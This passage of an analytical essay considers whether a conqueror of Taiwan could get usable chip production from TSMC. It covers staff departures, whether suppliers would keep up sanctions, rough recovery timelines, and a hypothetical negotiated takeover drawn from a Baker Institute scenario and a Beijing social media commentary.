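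Most of the staff would probably still be on the island. Yadav and Reason doubt that an evacuation would work, because organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance, persuade them to leave and get them out during a war. The Soviet Union got good work from German engineers it had deported against their will, but they mostly worked on a few prototypes. Running a fab at high yield requires thousands of people to work carefully every day. Even experienced people can't restore everything quickly. Zeiss's separated staff spent years recreating lost papers.

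Suppliers might not keep withholding service from captured fabs, either. The Council on Foreign Relations assumes that Washington would bar American firms from servicing them. But the Baker Institute thinks it "very plausible" that American allies, and powerful groups within the United States, would refuse to cut off a TSMC under Chinese control because of the high cost to their own economies. It compares this with Western governments' reluctance to sanction Russian oil exports heavily after 2022. Yadav and Reason also doubt that sanctions would last.

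This objection is strongest if the fabs are intact and still exporting. If they have stopped, the world has already lost the chips, and a supplier gains less by breaking with the others. Suppliers would then have to decide whether to help restart a plant for a government that had just started a war. Some would be tempted, since TSMC is among their biggest customers, but an outright invasion would make helping politically difficult for years.

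A conqueror would probably get few leading-edge chips from Taiwan for at least a few years. Some production of older chips within a year or two seems plausible if the buildings and power supply survive. These estimates are rough because the timing depends on the damage and on decisions people have not yet had to make.

### Taking over TSMC as a going concern

China might avoid most of these problems if it could gain control of TSMC without a battle. The Baker Institute describes a hypothetical crisis in 2027 in which Chinese military exercises frighten away shipping and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company for $153 billion, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts. Air and sea traffic could resume, and the company's staff and suppliers would still be in place. The institute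 considers this unlikely, but suggests defences such as a government veto over any takeover and employee shares that lapse under Chinese control.

In August 2026, *Hupan Kanju*, a Beijing social media account that writes about Taiwan, also imagined TSMC continuing much as it is after unification. Its commentary, as summarised by yam News, proposes three guarantees to TSMC and the Taiwanese public. The company would keep its management autonomy and its ability to build up technology. It would gain closer access to the mainland's huge market and manufacturing base. Smaller suppliers and service firms would grow along with it, so that ordinary people shared the benefits.

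The commentary came from one social media account, which doesn't set Chinese policy, and was partly a reply to American talk of destroying the fabs. But it attributes TSMC's success to long research and global cooperation and favors keeping the managers in charge, which the history of captured industry supports. Germany got far more from French factories by placing orders with their owners than the Soviet Union got from machines that rusted beside German railway lines.

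Beijing could offer those guarantees to TSMC's managers and staff, who might not believe them after watching what happened to Hong Kong, but it could not offer them on behalf of ASML, Applied Materials or the Japanese chemical companies. French factories in 1940 could keep running on German orders and the raw materials Germany allowed them, whereas TSMC's newest fabs would still need parts and technicians from countries that had opposed the takeover.
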